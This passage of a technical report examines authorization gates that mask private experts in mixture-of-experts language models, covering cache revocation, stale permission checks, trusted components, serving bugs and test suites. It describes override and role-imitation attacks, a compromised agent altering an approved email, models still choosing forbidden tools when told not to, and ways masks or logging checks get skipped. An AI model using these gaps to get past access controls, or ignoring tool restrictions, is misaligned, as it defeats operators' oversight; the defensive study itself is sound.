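| Rebuild | Processing the remaining text again | Works | Works if the new run uses τ = 0 |
| Truncate | Very little | Works if everything after the cut is unwanted | Keeps only tokens from before the authorized part |
| Restore a copy | Memory for the copy | Works if the copy is old enough | Works only if the copy came from a denied run |

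Truncating the cache is the obvious choice when an agent abandons its latest step, but after a revocation, truncation may leave nothing to reuse. If the engineer was authorized from her first message, every token in her cache went through private experts, so the server would normally have to rebuild the cache for the whole conversation with the public experts.

In principle, a rebuild could take much less computation for Qwen. For the same text, authorized and denied runs perform the same calculations until layer 46's experts run, so only the keys and values of layer 47 need to change. A server that had saved the vector aₜ for each token could start the rebuild from those vectors. This would take extra memory, and nobody has reported trying it.

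Clearing the whole server's cache would also remove the stale entries, but it would slow down every other user. For a server with 64 users, Zhang and Yang estimate that rebuilding one user's cache would add 101 milliseconds of work, while clearing and rebuilding all 64 caches would add 6,481 milliseconds.

Rebuilding the cache does not remove restricted answers from the transcript. The user has already read those answers, so keeping them reveals nothing new to her, but the public experts might help her develop them further. An operator may want to delete them before rebuilding.

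### When a permission changes after the check

Suppose the engineer leaves her job at noon, and the hospital removes her permission. To save time, the gateway may cache each permission for five minutes before checking the policy service again. If it last checked just before noon, she could still start an authorized request at 12:04. If that answer takes a minute to generate, the private experts will stay active for her request until 12:05. A user who expects to lose access could start a long task just before losing it.

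Security engineers call a stale decision a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The resolver makes the right decision, but the facts change before the system acts on it. Having the gateway cache decisions for less time shortens this gap but increases the load on the policy service.

If the server checks the permission again during an answer and τ has changed from 1 to 0 after 300 tokens, the mask switches to the public experts for token 301. But that token still attends to the keys and values of 300 tokens from the authorized run, so the answer continues with the leak through layer 47. The server has to stop the answer or rebuild the cache before continuing, and it cannot take back text it has already sent.

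A delay matters more if the model can act, because a payment or a deleted file may be impossible to reverse. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, proposes a second check at the moment when an action takes effect. When the system first approves an action a, it records the current security state z and a random number n that it will accept only once. It then computes a keyed fingerprint,

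w = MAC_k(a, π(z), n),

where π(z) selects the facts that the approval depends on, such as the user, the authority behind the request and the version of the policy.

Just before the action, a trusted program outside the model reads the current state and checks it against w. It also confirms that the permission is still valid and that nobody has used n before. If everything matches, the program, in a single step, carries out the action and marks n as used. If the engineer's permission ended at noon, a scan she approved at 11:59 would fail this check at 12:01.

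Shu tested the method on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that include attacks. A separate program changed the circumstances of some actions after approval, which made 4,403 actions invalid and left 5,899 valid.

| What the system checks | Invalid actions carried out | Valid actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 4,403 (100%) | 5,899 (100%) |
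| Only the action, again at execution | 2,665 (60.5%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| Only the permission and related state, again at execution | 1,719 (39.0%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| Action and state together at execution | 0 | 5,899 (100%) |

The changes were artificial, so these figures show that the check responds to the facts it records, but not how often permissions change in practice. Shu's method did less well on CONTINUITY, an outside test suite. It allowed all 700 harmless cases but carried out invalid actions in 25% of 2,560 attacks, while the system that came with the suite carried out none. The failures involved facts that π(z) left out, such as where a piece of data came from.

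Recording too much also causes errors. An earlier version of the method compared the internal identifier of the authorization record. The test system sometimes created a new record with the same permissions, and the method then refused valid actions. Similarly, if a policy tag included the engineer's login session, she would lose her cache every time she logged in again, even if her access had not changed.

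Shu tested tool actions, not KV caches, but a model server could use a simpler version of the same check. The policy service could give each account a version number that goes up whenever the account's permissions change, and the server could check that the number hasn't changed before each forward pass. Creating and verifying Shu's fingerprint took a median of 87 microseconds, which would add about 0.4% to a 20-millisecond pass. In a setup that also saved each single-use number to permanent storage, the median was 21.1 milliseconds, longer than the pass itself. That delay is easier to justify for a tool action than for every token.

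The server also needs a rule for when the policy service stops responding mid-session. It could trust the last known permission for a short, fixed time, but if that time runs out, failing closed means treating τ as 0. The server must then also rebuild the cache, or the public experts will produce the engineer's next answer using private results still in the cache.

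## What has to be trusted for the gate to hold

A policy mask excludes private experts only if the server applies it, and a policy tag protects a cache only if the cache manager compares it with the request. Huang and Singh therefore promise module non-participation only if every component on a list of trusted components works correctly and is uncompromised. Older work on computer security offers a way to decide what belongs on such a list.

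### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

In the early 1970s, the United States Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, even if some of them ran hostile programs on it. Its advisers proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

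- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

If a system skips the check for some program, perhaps to save time, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.

In its criteria for evaluating secure computers, the Department of Defense (1985) used the term trusted computing base for all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. Anything outside the base can fail without breaking the policy. The department warned that confidence in the checks becomes harder to justify as the base grows. Even a sound base relies on administrators to enter correct information, such as each user's clearance.

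In an authorization-gated model, the private experts are the protected resource, and the policy mask controls access to them. The mask is small enough to verify exhaustively. Qwen has two masked layers, each with 128 public and 16 private experts, and τ has two possible values, so a short program can check all 2 × 144 × 2 = 576 cases.

The rest of the server is much harder to verify, because it includes all the code that carries τ to the mask and runs the selected experts. The 1985 criteria give lower ratings to systems whose designers added security later. In such systems, the trusted base spreads through much of the software, and only testing can show how far to trust it. A gate added to an existing model server has the same weakness.

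### Six trusted parts

Huang and Singh name six parts. The table gives an invented failure for each one and shows whether the route log would reveal it.

| Trusted part | What it does | Possible failure | What a denied user gains | Would the route log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and policy services | Establish who sent a request and what they may use | The operator approves an impostor's account | Everything an authorized user has | No, the request looks authorized |
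| Policy-to-mask compilation | Turns permissions into mask values | The list of private experts omits one | That expert, whenever it scores highly | Only with a separate list of private experts |
| Routing code | Applies the mask and selects experts | One path through the code skips the mask | Any private expert | Yes, if that path also writes to the log |
| Signed model and checkpoint manifests | Identify the approved files of weights | Someone signs a public model trained on restricted material | The restricted skill, through public experts | No |
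| Per-request cache separation | Keeps stored keys and values apart | The cache manager skips the tag check | Results or text from an authorized session | No, because no private expert runs |
| Audit instrumentation | Records which experts ran | Logging stops when traffic is heavy | Nothing directly, but other failures go unnoticed | Only if someone looks for missing entries |

An auditor can use the log to confirm that routing followed τ, but not that τ was right. An impostor's requests run private experts under τ = 1, just as the hospital engineer's do. To find the impostor, the auditor would have to compare the log with outside records, such as the hospital's staff list.

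A log can also share a fault with the code it audits. Suppose a layer numbers its public experts 0 to 127 and its private experts 128 to 143, but the code that builds the mask starts the private range at 129. Denied requests can then run expert 128. If the log uses the same incorrect range to label experts, it will label expert 128 as public and show no private selections.

Huang and Singh reduced this risk by attaching a hook, a function that runs whenever a particular module runs, to each of the 32 private experts. The hooks worked independently of the route logger and counted 11,616 rows of input, the same number as the log. A hook on expert 128 would detect its use regardless of its label in the table. Huang and Singh acknowledge that this is neither a formal proof nor a check of the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor.

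A manifest lists the approved files with a fingerprint of each, and a signature identifies who approved the list. The server can use the manifest to detect a damaged or substituted file, but the signature doesn't show what the weights can do. If engineers later trained the public experts on exploit code and signed the result, every denied user would gain that skill while the log still showed no private experts.

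Unlike the other parts, the audit instrumentation isn't needed for the mask to work. Huang and Singh include it because they verify their guarantee from the recorded routes. An auditor can detect missing entries by counting. If each masked layer runs eight experts per token, a request that processes 500 tokens through two such layers should leave 8,000 entries.

A complete log is also sensitive. Expert choices can give away a prompt's text, and Huang and Singh warn that route traces can also expose policy metadata. They call for access controls and limits on how long operators keep the traces. Someone who read the hospital's log could see which accounts can get help with exploits, and so which one to steal. A burst of use at three in the morning might reveal that the hospital was investigating a break-in.

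For most requests, operators could record only τ and the number of private selections. That would be enough to check for forbidden use, but not to investigate a suspected logging fault. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full traces for a small sample of requests and delete them soon.

### Misrouted requests and a faulty top-k

Huang and Singh's list does not name every part of a model service that can break the gate. The unnamed parts include the compiler that translates the model into processor instructions, the scheduler that forms batches, and the load balancer that chooses a server for each request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes failures in two of these that involved no attacker. The faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 and were unrelated to permissions, but similar faults could defeat an authorization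 gate.

On 5 August, Anthropic began sending some short requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long prompts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August made the problem much worse, and 16% of requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was also sticky, so later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first.

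Even when an operator keeps private experts on separate machines, the authorized servers must still check τ, because this kind of fault could send them a denied request. Sticky routing would then tend to keep sending that user's requests to the same servers.

The compiler fault affected a top-k operation, which Anthropic used to choose the next token. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the server sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug.

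The server was using approximate top-k, a faster method that may make mistakes among low-ranked tokens. Because of the compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

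The policy mask also relies on top-k, in this case to choose experts. No wording in a request can raise a private expert's masked score of −∞, but a faulty top-k operation might select that expert anyway. An attacker could not easily control such a fault, but could send many requests at once and hope to produce a batch size that triggers it.

Testing might miss the fault because hooks and detailed logs add operations around the model. A gate could pass an audit with this instrumentation on and fail after the operator removes it to save time.

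A safer design would give the top-k operation only the public experts' scores when τ is 0. A faulty result could then select the wrong public expert, but the list would contain no private expert to select.

In Huang and Singh's early trials of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 8-bit numbers, a kernel performed an invalid calculation when an expert received no tokens, so they changed the number format before training. Empty experts are routine in a gated model because a batch of denied requests leaves every private expert without tokens. Operators therefore need to test that case whenever they change kernels or number formats. Huang and Singh also advise retesting cache and batch isolation after any change to the serving software.

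### Checks that an optimization can skip

Serving programs can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it later without running the Python code that produced it. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang and colleagues place content checks inside vLLM and point out that replaying operations this way can prevent a check from running.

If Python code uses an ordinary `if` statement to choose between private and public experts, and the server makes its recording during an authorized request, the recording contains only the private branch. Replaying it would run private experts for everyone. If Python code also wrote the route log, the replay would add no entry. To work correctly, the recorded operations have to read the current τ from memory on every replay.

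Zhang and colleagues put their observation step inside the recording. On each forward pass, it writes the current step number to memory, and the system compares that with the expected number. A mismatch means the observation did not run, so the user receives a fixed refusal. When the researchers removed the observation step after startup, the system refused all 384 affected requests. It also refused to start in all 11 unsupported configurations they tested.

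An authorization gate could use the same method to confirm that the mask ran. The server would then verify for each request that the system invoked the check, rather than assume that it always does.

Configuration belongs in the trusted base too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a series of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the company's coding product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added an instruction to keep answers short, and changed how the software handled sessions idle for more than an hour.

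The session change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it on every later turn. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because the problem affected only stale sessions.

A similar mistake in a gate's settings could be just as hard to notice. Suppose a configuration file lists layer 46 for masking but omits layer 47, where Qwen also has private experts. The router at layer 47 would then select from both pools without restriction, and a log that covered only the layers in that file would not show the error. The server could prevent this by starting only if the masked layers match those that the signed manifest lists as having private experts.

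### A gate around actions

An authorization system that controls only actions can leave the model out of the trusted base. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, assume that an attacker fully controls the AI agent and any agents working for it. Their system has to trust four other things:

- the screen where the user approves an action, the key that signs the approval, and the registers of keys and roles
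- the code that works out the identity, policy and other facts that apply to a request
- the database of current permissions, with a reliable clock
- the program that holds the credentials for outside services and sends requests to them

For example, a user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. A compromised agent changes the recipient just before the email goes out. The program with the credentials compares the request with the approved one and rejects it because the recipients differ. If the email service's reply to an approved request gets lost, the system holds on to the original permission until it learns whether the email went out, so a retry cannot send a second one.

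When Tong and colleagues gave an attacker full control of the agent, the system blocked all 44 attacks and let through all 44 matching legitimate requests. The strictest version, which allowed only actions on an exact list, reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

Keeping the four parts separate limits the damage from some failures. Someone who stole the key that confirms a user's presence could fake that confirmation but could not create the underlying approval. But an attacker who took over the permission database or the program that holds the credentials would defeat the main guarantee.

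The operator also has to list every route by which the agent could act, including credentials, network addresses and running programs. An old password left where the agent can read it would let the agent bypass the whole system. The prototype checks that the deployment matches the operator's list, but it does not find routes the operator left out.

### Why the forward pass needs a larger trusted base

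A tool call is a message from one program to another, so a separate machine can hold the credentials, check the call and refuse to carry it out, whatever happened inside the model. But the private experts share a server with the rest of the model, and the program that runs the model also runs them for authorized users. Once their weights are in memory, a bug in that program or in a kernel could cause them to be applied to the wrong request.

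Zhang and colleagues trust a similarly large set of components: the model, the serving engine, the detectors, the policy and their own software. Their design borrows from Linux Security Modules, a standard way to add access checks to the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). They acknowledge that their design does not inherit the kernel's isolation or resistance to tampering.

In return, a gate inside the model can control help that the model gives without using a tool. If an outsider asks for a working exploit, the model can write it directly in its answer. AID-Guard would have no action to check, whereas the policy mask would withhold the private experts before the model generated any text. Zhang and colleagues' system could also hold back the answer, but only if its detectors classified the content as harmful.

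An operator who needs to control only payments, emails or scans can rely on the smaller set of trusted components around those actions. To restrict a skill that users can obtain as text, the operator must trust the model server.

### Separate checks for tools and retrieval

Huang and Singh require independent authorization for tools, retrieval and later actions. The hospital's vulnerability scanner cannot rely on the model's own gate, because a call looks the same whichever experts produced it.

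The risk is greatest when the tool trusts the model server as a whole. If the scanner accepts every call from that server, a denied user's call arrives with the server's authority. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own authority. To avoid this, the gateway can send the user's identity to the scanner separately from the text of the call, and the scanner can check that user's permission.

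Permission to use the private experts should not count as permission to use tools. For the hospital engineer, τ = 1 means she may get help with exploits, but it does not specify which machines she may scan. The scanner must therefore check the target address as well as her identity. Under Tong and colleagues' proposed approach, she could approve a scan of one test server, and the system would reject the call if her agent changed the address.

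Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. If the search program uses an account that can read everything, it might add the hospital's confidential list of unpatched machines to a denied user's prompt. The public experts could then summarize the list even though no private expert ran.

The search program should exclude forbidden documents before it ranks the rest, just as the policy mask excludes forbidden experts before top-k. If it instead picks the ten best matches and then removes eight that the user isn't allowed to read, the user gets only two documents, and the short list suggests that restricted documents on the subject exist. A permitted document that ranked eleventh would also be missing.

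### Making the trusted base smaller

The operator has fewer components to trust if the servers that handle denied users don't hold the private experts, but it still has to trust the identity service, the manifests and the servers that handle authorized users.

Trusted hardware can protect the authorized servers from the computers and staff that host them. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. Some graphics processors, including Nvidia's H100, offer similar protection.

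Remote attestation lets another computer check which software is running there. The checking computer sends a random number n, and the processor returns

Sign_k(H(software), n),

where H(software) is a fingerprint of the software that the processor loaded and k is a secret key protected by the hardware. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply.

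An operator could use this to control which servers can load the private experts. The operator would store them encrypted, and a key service would release the decryption key only to servers with an approved fingerprint. If someone removed the mask from the server program, the fingerprint would change and the server would not receive the key. The same would happen if a setting omitted layer 47, provided the fingerprint covered the configuration file.

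Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is correct. In Anthropic's top-k failure, the affected servers were running the software the company had deployed. If that software had been on the approved list, the servers would have passed attestation.

A correct fingerprint also does not show whether the identity service approved the right person. A resolver with the correct fingerprint will still return τ = 1 if a trusted record wrongly gives an impostor permission. The fingerprint normally describes the software at startup, so an attacker who exploits a bug later may change what the program does without changing the fingerprint.

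The hardware therefore reduces how much the operator has to trust the host's operating system and administrators, but the operator now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its signing keys and its resistance to physical attacks and side channels.

This exchange is most useful against dishonest staff and intruders on the host, whom Huang and Singh exclude from their threat model. An attacker who can only send requests cannot replace the server software and is more likely to benefit from a bug in the approved version. Simpler routing code and a check that the mask ran would probably protect against that attacker better than attestation would.

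## How authorization gates have been tested

An auditor who wants to test module non-participation has to record which modules ran, because the model's output alone doesn't show this. Suppose an outsider asks for a working exploit and the model refuses. The policy mask may have kept the private experts out, but the refusal could also have come from the public experts' safety training, or from private experts that did run. If the model writes the exploit instead, the gate may still have worked, because the public experts may already have been able to write it.

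### Blocked requests and real denials

Counting blocked requests can mislead even when the gate controls only actions. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, programs that review an AI agent's action before it takes effect. Each of their 50 scenarios keeps the action fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. Two versions allow the action and two forbid it, so a guardrail that blocks everything gets half the cases wrong. For example, a refund may be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after it is withdrawn.

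In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to return a structured review with its findings and evidence. None of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it could not read a decision in the model's reply. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went through. When the researchers forced the replies into the required format, 71 permitted actions went through and still no forbidden ones, an improvement that a count of blocked attacks would have missed.

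Other tests score the text of the model's answers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often terms restricted to one department appear in an answer, and how often users get past the restriction by impersonating a role. These are sensible measures for confidential words, but they don't show which part of the model produced them.

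### Sixty-four scenarios

Huang and Singh wrote 64 scenarios, eight in each of eight families, and fixed them before the test. The scenarios produce 152 policy events, each a single decision to allow or deny a request. The right decision was to allow in 56 events and to deny in 96. The suite passes only if no denied event selects a private expert. They also recorded the model's most likely next token, but it did not count toward the result.

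They publish only the total numbers of allowed and denied events. The last two columns below are inferred from their descriptions of the families and add up to those totals.

| Family | Attack or change | Required result | Allowed events | Denied events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | The user tells the model to ignore a denial | No private expert runs | 0 | 8 |
| Role imitation | User text claims a higher role or an authorization | No private expert runs | 0 | 8 |
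| Private names | The prompt uses names of private tools, experts or tasks | No private expert runs | 0 | 8 |
| Missing metadata | The authorization field is absent | The resolver denies | 0 | 8 |
| Malformed metadata | The field has the wrong name, type or structure | The resolver denies | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed batch | Eight rows alternate between allow and deny | Each row uses only its own pool | 32 | 32 |
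| Allow, deny, allow | One request receives three decisions in turn | No private expert runs under denial, and access then returns | 16 | 8 |
| Cache isolation | A denied request receives an authorized cache, then runs without it | The server rejects the cache, and the clean run gives the expected result | 8 | 16 |
| **Total** | | | **56** | **96** |

No private expert ran in any of the 96 denied events, and all 152 decisions matched the resolver's rule. In the 56 allowed events, the masked layers ran only private experts. The allowed events are a necessary control because the denied events would also have shown zero private selections if the private experts had failed to load. A crash would have had the same result, but no scenario caused one.

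### Allow, deny, allow

Huang and Singh run a request three times with the same saved weights, first with permission, then without it, and then with permission restored. Without the third run, a fault that disabled the private experts after the first run would look like a successful denial. If the private experts return in the third run and the answer matches the first one, the lack of permission is a much better explanation than a fault for their absence in the second. The third run also detects a denial that stays in force after the user regains access.

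On 200 tool-use problems, Qwen's third run exactly reproduced the outputs of its first, and no private expert ran when authorization was denied. The same was true of DeepSeek on 100 problems.

In the stress test, the software cleared stored state between the three decisions. This isolates the effect of the permission, but the test did not cover live conversations in which the permission changes halfway through an answer.

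### Counting what ran

The route log records which experts the router chose, but a fault between the router and the experts could make the server run different ones, so hooks on Qwen's 32 private experts count actual use. An expert processes all the tokens assigned to it in one call, so each hook counts both calls and rows of input. The hooks recorded 931 calls and 11,616 rows, and the row count matched the log. Denied requests that ran outside mixed batches triggered no calls.

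In a mixed batch, private experts should run for the authorized rows, so calls to them don't by themselves indicate a failure. Comparing totals can also miss a failure, because the totals would still match if the server swapped an authorized row with a denied one after writing the log. A hook that recorded a request identifier with each row would detect the swap.

The counts also suggest the test was small. If every authorized token used eight private experts in both layers, 11,616 rows represent 726 tokens, or about 13 for each of the 56 allowed events. Each expert normally runs at most once per forward pass, so 931 calls across 32 experts require at least 30 passes. If each event or batch of events took one pass, the allowed events would need 32 passes. Huang and Singh do not give the prompt lengths, but these figures are consistent with one pass over a short prompt for each event or batch.

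The tool-use benchmarks tested longer answers, with the model able to generate up to 512 tokens at a time. No private expert ran for denied requests in these tests either.

### A switched adapter

After the main experiments, Huang and Singh tested whether an ordinary LoRA adapter with an on-off switch would give the same guarantee. They used the adapter they had trained earlier for comparison. It modifies three weight matrices in each of 128 public experts at each of two layers, or 768 matrices in total. LoRA adds an A matrix and a B matrix to each one, so the audit needed 1,536 hooks.

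They ran the same 200 problems with the adapter allowed, denied and allowed again.

| Condition | Calls to adapter matrices |
|---|---|
| Allowed | 2,887,794 |
| Denied | 1,225 |
| Allowed again | 2,887,794 |

The second allowed run reproduced the outputs of the first byte for byte. The adapter's score on ToolFailBench fell by 17.3 points under denial, the same gap as for the private experts. The hooks recorded 1,225 calls under denial, about 0.042% of the number under permission, so the adapter was not completely absent, even though the switch appeared to work when judged by the answers alone.

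Huang and Singh do not explain these calls. There were fewer calls than hooked matrices, so a single forward pass in which the switch acted late could account for nearly all of them. The total is also an odd number, although A and B normally run as a pair, so at least one matrix seems to have run without its partner, possibly because the switch interrupted the computation. The published totals don't show which requests or passes were involved, and call counts cannot establish whether the adapter's output reached the answer.

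This switch did not meet the standard of zero calls, but other ways of disabling an adapter may still be able to. An operator could keep the adapter's weights off the servers that handle denied users, or send denied requests through code that contains no adapter. If the same hooks then counted zero calls, the adapter would have passed the same test as the private experts.

There is still a practical reason to expect more trouble with adapters of this kind. The adapter sits inside public experts that denied requests need, so its switch has to work in 768 places, while the policy mask removes the private experts at two routers. But the comparison also favored the private experts, because Huang and Singh designed their software around this guarantee and added the adapter's switch after training.

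Other work on adapters has not settled the question. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a gate that sends any request that lacks the right key to an adapter trained to resist leaking personal data. It reports how often attacks succeed and which adapter the gate selects. The record of selections is similar to a route log, so it could miss stray calls like the 1,225 above.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) runs a single adapter inside trusted hardware. It leaves services with several adapters to future work, for which it proposes alternating adapters from different owners and checking both the routing and the objects actually in memory.

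### Breaking the checks on purpose

Huang and Singh's scenarios test how a gate handles hostile or damaged inputs when all its trusted components work. Another kind of test breaks a component and checks whether the system detects the failure. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on their content checks, which read a model's activations while it generates text.

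The startup check confirms that each capture happens at the right module, has the right size and ran while the server was starting. It rejected 11 unsupported configurations, including a compiled model without the step that captures activations.

The researchers then bypassed the startup check to break the system while it was running. They removed the capture step for 384 requests and dropped one observation from each of 32 others. All 416 requests failed closed and returned only a fixed refusal, and the requests around them kept their own state.

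An execution record makes this possible. For each request, the system notes whether an observation arrived for every token position that the policy covers, and whether every check that came due took place. The record contains no judgment about the content. When the request ends, the system assigns the first of these outcomes that applies:

- **Execution failed:** an observation is missing, or a check that came due did not run.
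- **Not reached:** the answer ended before the point where a check was due.
- **Completed:** every required observation and check took place.

Suppose a policy checks the evidence after token 64. If the observation for token 50 is missing from a 200-token answer, execution has failed, and the user gets the fixed refusal even if all the other evidence looks harmless. A 40-token answer never reaches the check, so the system follows the operator's preset rule for short answers. In 5,704 tests with short answers, the system never misjudged which ones had ended too early.

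A route log needs similar protection, because a count of zero private selections can mean either that the mask worked or that the logger stopped. The server could withhold an answer if the log had no entry for one of the answer's tokens in a masked layer.

Huang and Singh report no run of their 64 scenarios with the mask removed. Such a run would confirm that the log catches a broken gate. It would also show how hard the scenarios are. If the router seldom chose private experts even without the mask, zero selections with the mask would be weaker evidence that it works.

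### What zero failures can show

If the 96 denied events were independent random trials, the largest failure rate p compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence, would satisfy

(1 − p)⁹⁶ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3.1%. That would be a poor guarantee. An attacker facing a gate that failed 3.1% of the time would have about a 96% chance of getting through within 100 independent attempts.

The calculation also wrongly treats the events as independent random samples. Huang and Singh chose the events, and many of them share code, prompts or a batch. In the breakdown above, a third of the denied events come from eight mixed batches. Jing and colleagues handle similar dependence by keeping the four versions of each scenario together when they estimate uncertainty.

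Pooling the families can also hide a weak family. When Uppala told models in their prompts not to use certain tools, the models still chose them in 48% to 68% of scenarios. False claims of rank raised this to as much as 96%. For a family with only eight denied events, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 31%.

The code is a better reason for confidence than prompt tests. The mask depends only on τ, so if the server runs the code correctly, no wording can change the outcome, including wordings nobody has tested. Testing thousands more hostile prompts would add little, because faults in running the code usually depend on the server's state, such as a batch size or a skipped check, rather than on how persuasive the prompt is.

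The variety of server conditions therefore matters more than the number of prompts, but the evidence on it is limited. The 64-scenario results are for Qwen, while the evidence for DeepSeek comes from the repeated runs on 100 problems and a smaller audit. Huang and Singh did not test distributed serving, where several machines share the work, and their mixed batches had a fixed pattern of eight rows.

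Fixing the scenarios in advance prevented the testers from dropping an attack that succeeded, but the tests still covered only attacks they had thought of. Zabolotnii's gates for coding agents, for example, did much worse on cases that an outside model wrote than on his own.

### Evidence from other teams

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, a separate team (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) used the same masking method for another purpose, to find out what groups of experts do. They studied Command A+, an openly available model with 218 billion weights and 128 routed experts per layer, and masked groups of experts by setting their router scores to −∞ before top-k selection in vLLM. In a short check, the masked experts went from thousands of selections to none.

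This is evidence that the basic mechanism works on a larger model and in a widely used serving program. The researchers also repeated their experiments on a copy of the model split across eight graphics processors and found nearly the same effects, which is indirect evidence that masking can work there too. But they did not test attackers, user permissions or mixed-policy batches.

Their other results show why counting the modules that run is a more reliable test than comparing scores. Removing the experts most associated with mathematics also reduced general reasoning when the researchers measured accuracy on tasks. When they measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, the damage seemed largely confined to mathematics. The conclusion about what those experts did therefore depended on the measure, although the experts had stopped running in both cases.

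Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no replication of Huang and Singh's suite, no published criticism of it and no independent suite that records which modules run under denial. The benchmark by Jing and colleagues is independent, but it scores decisions and their effects rather than which modules run. Huang and Singh reran 40 allowed cases from their saved files and got identical transcripts. This is evidence that their setup is reproducible, but the rerun would also have reproduced a fault in their software.

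They call for independently maintained authorization test suites. An outside team could start by testing the conditions they left out, including prompts of unequal length, requests that join and leave a batch, permissions withdrawn while the model is answering, and a mask deliberately disabled at one layer.
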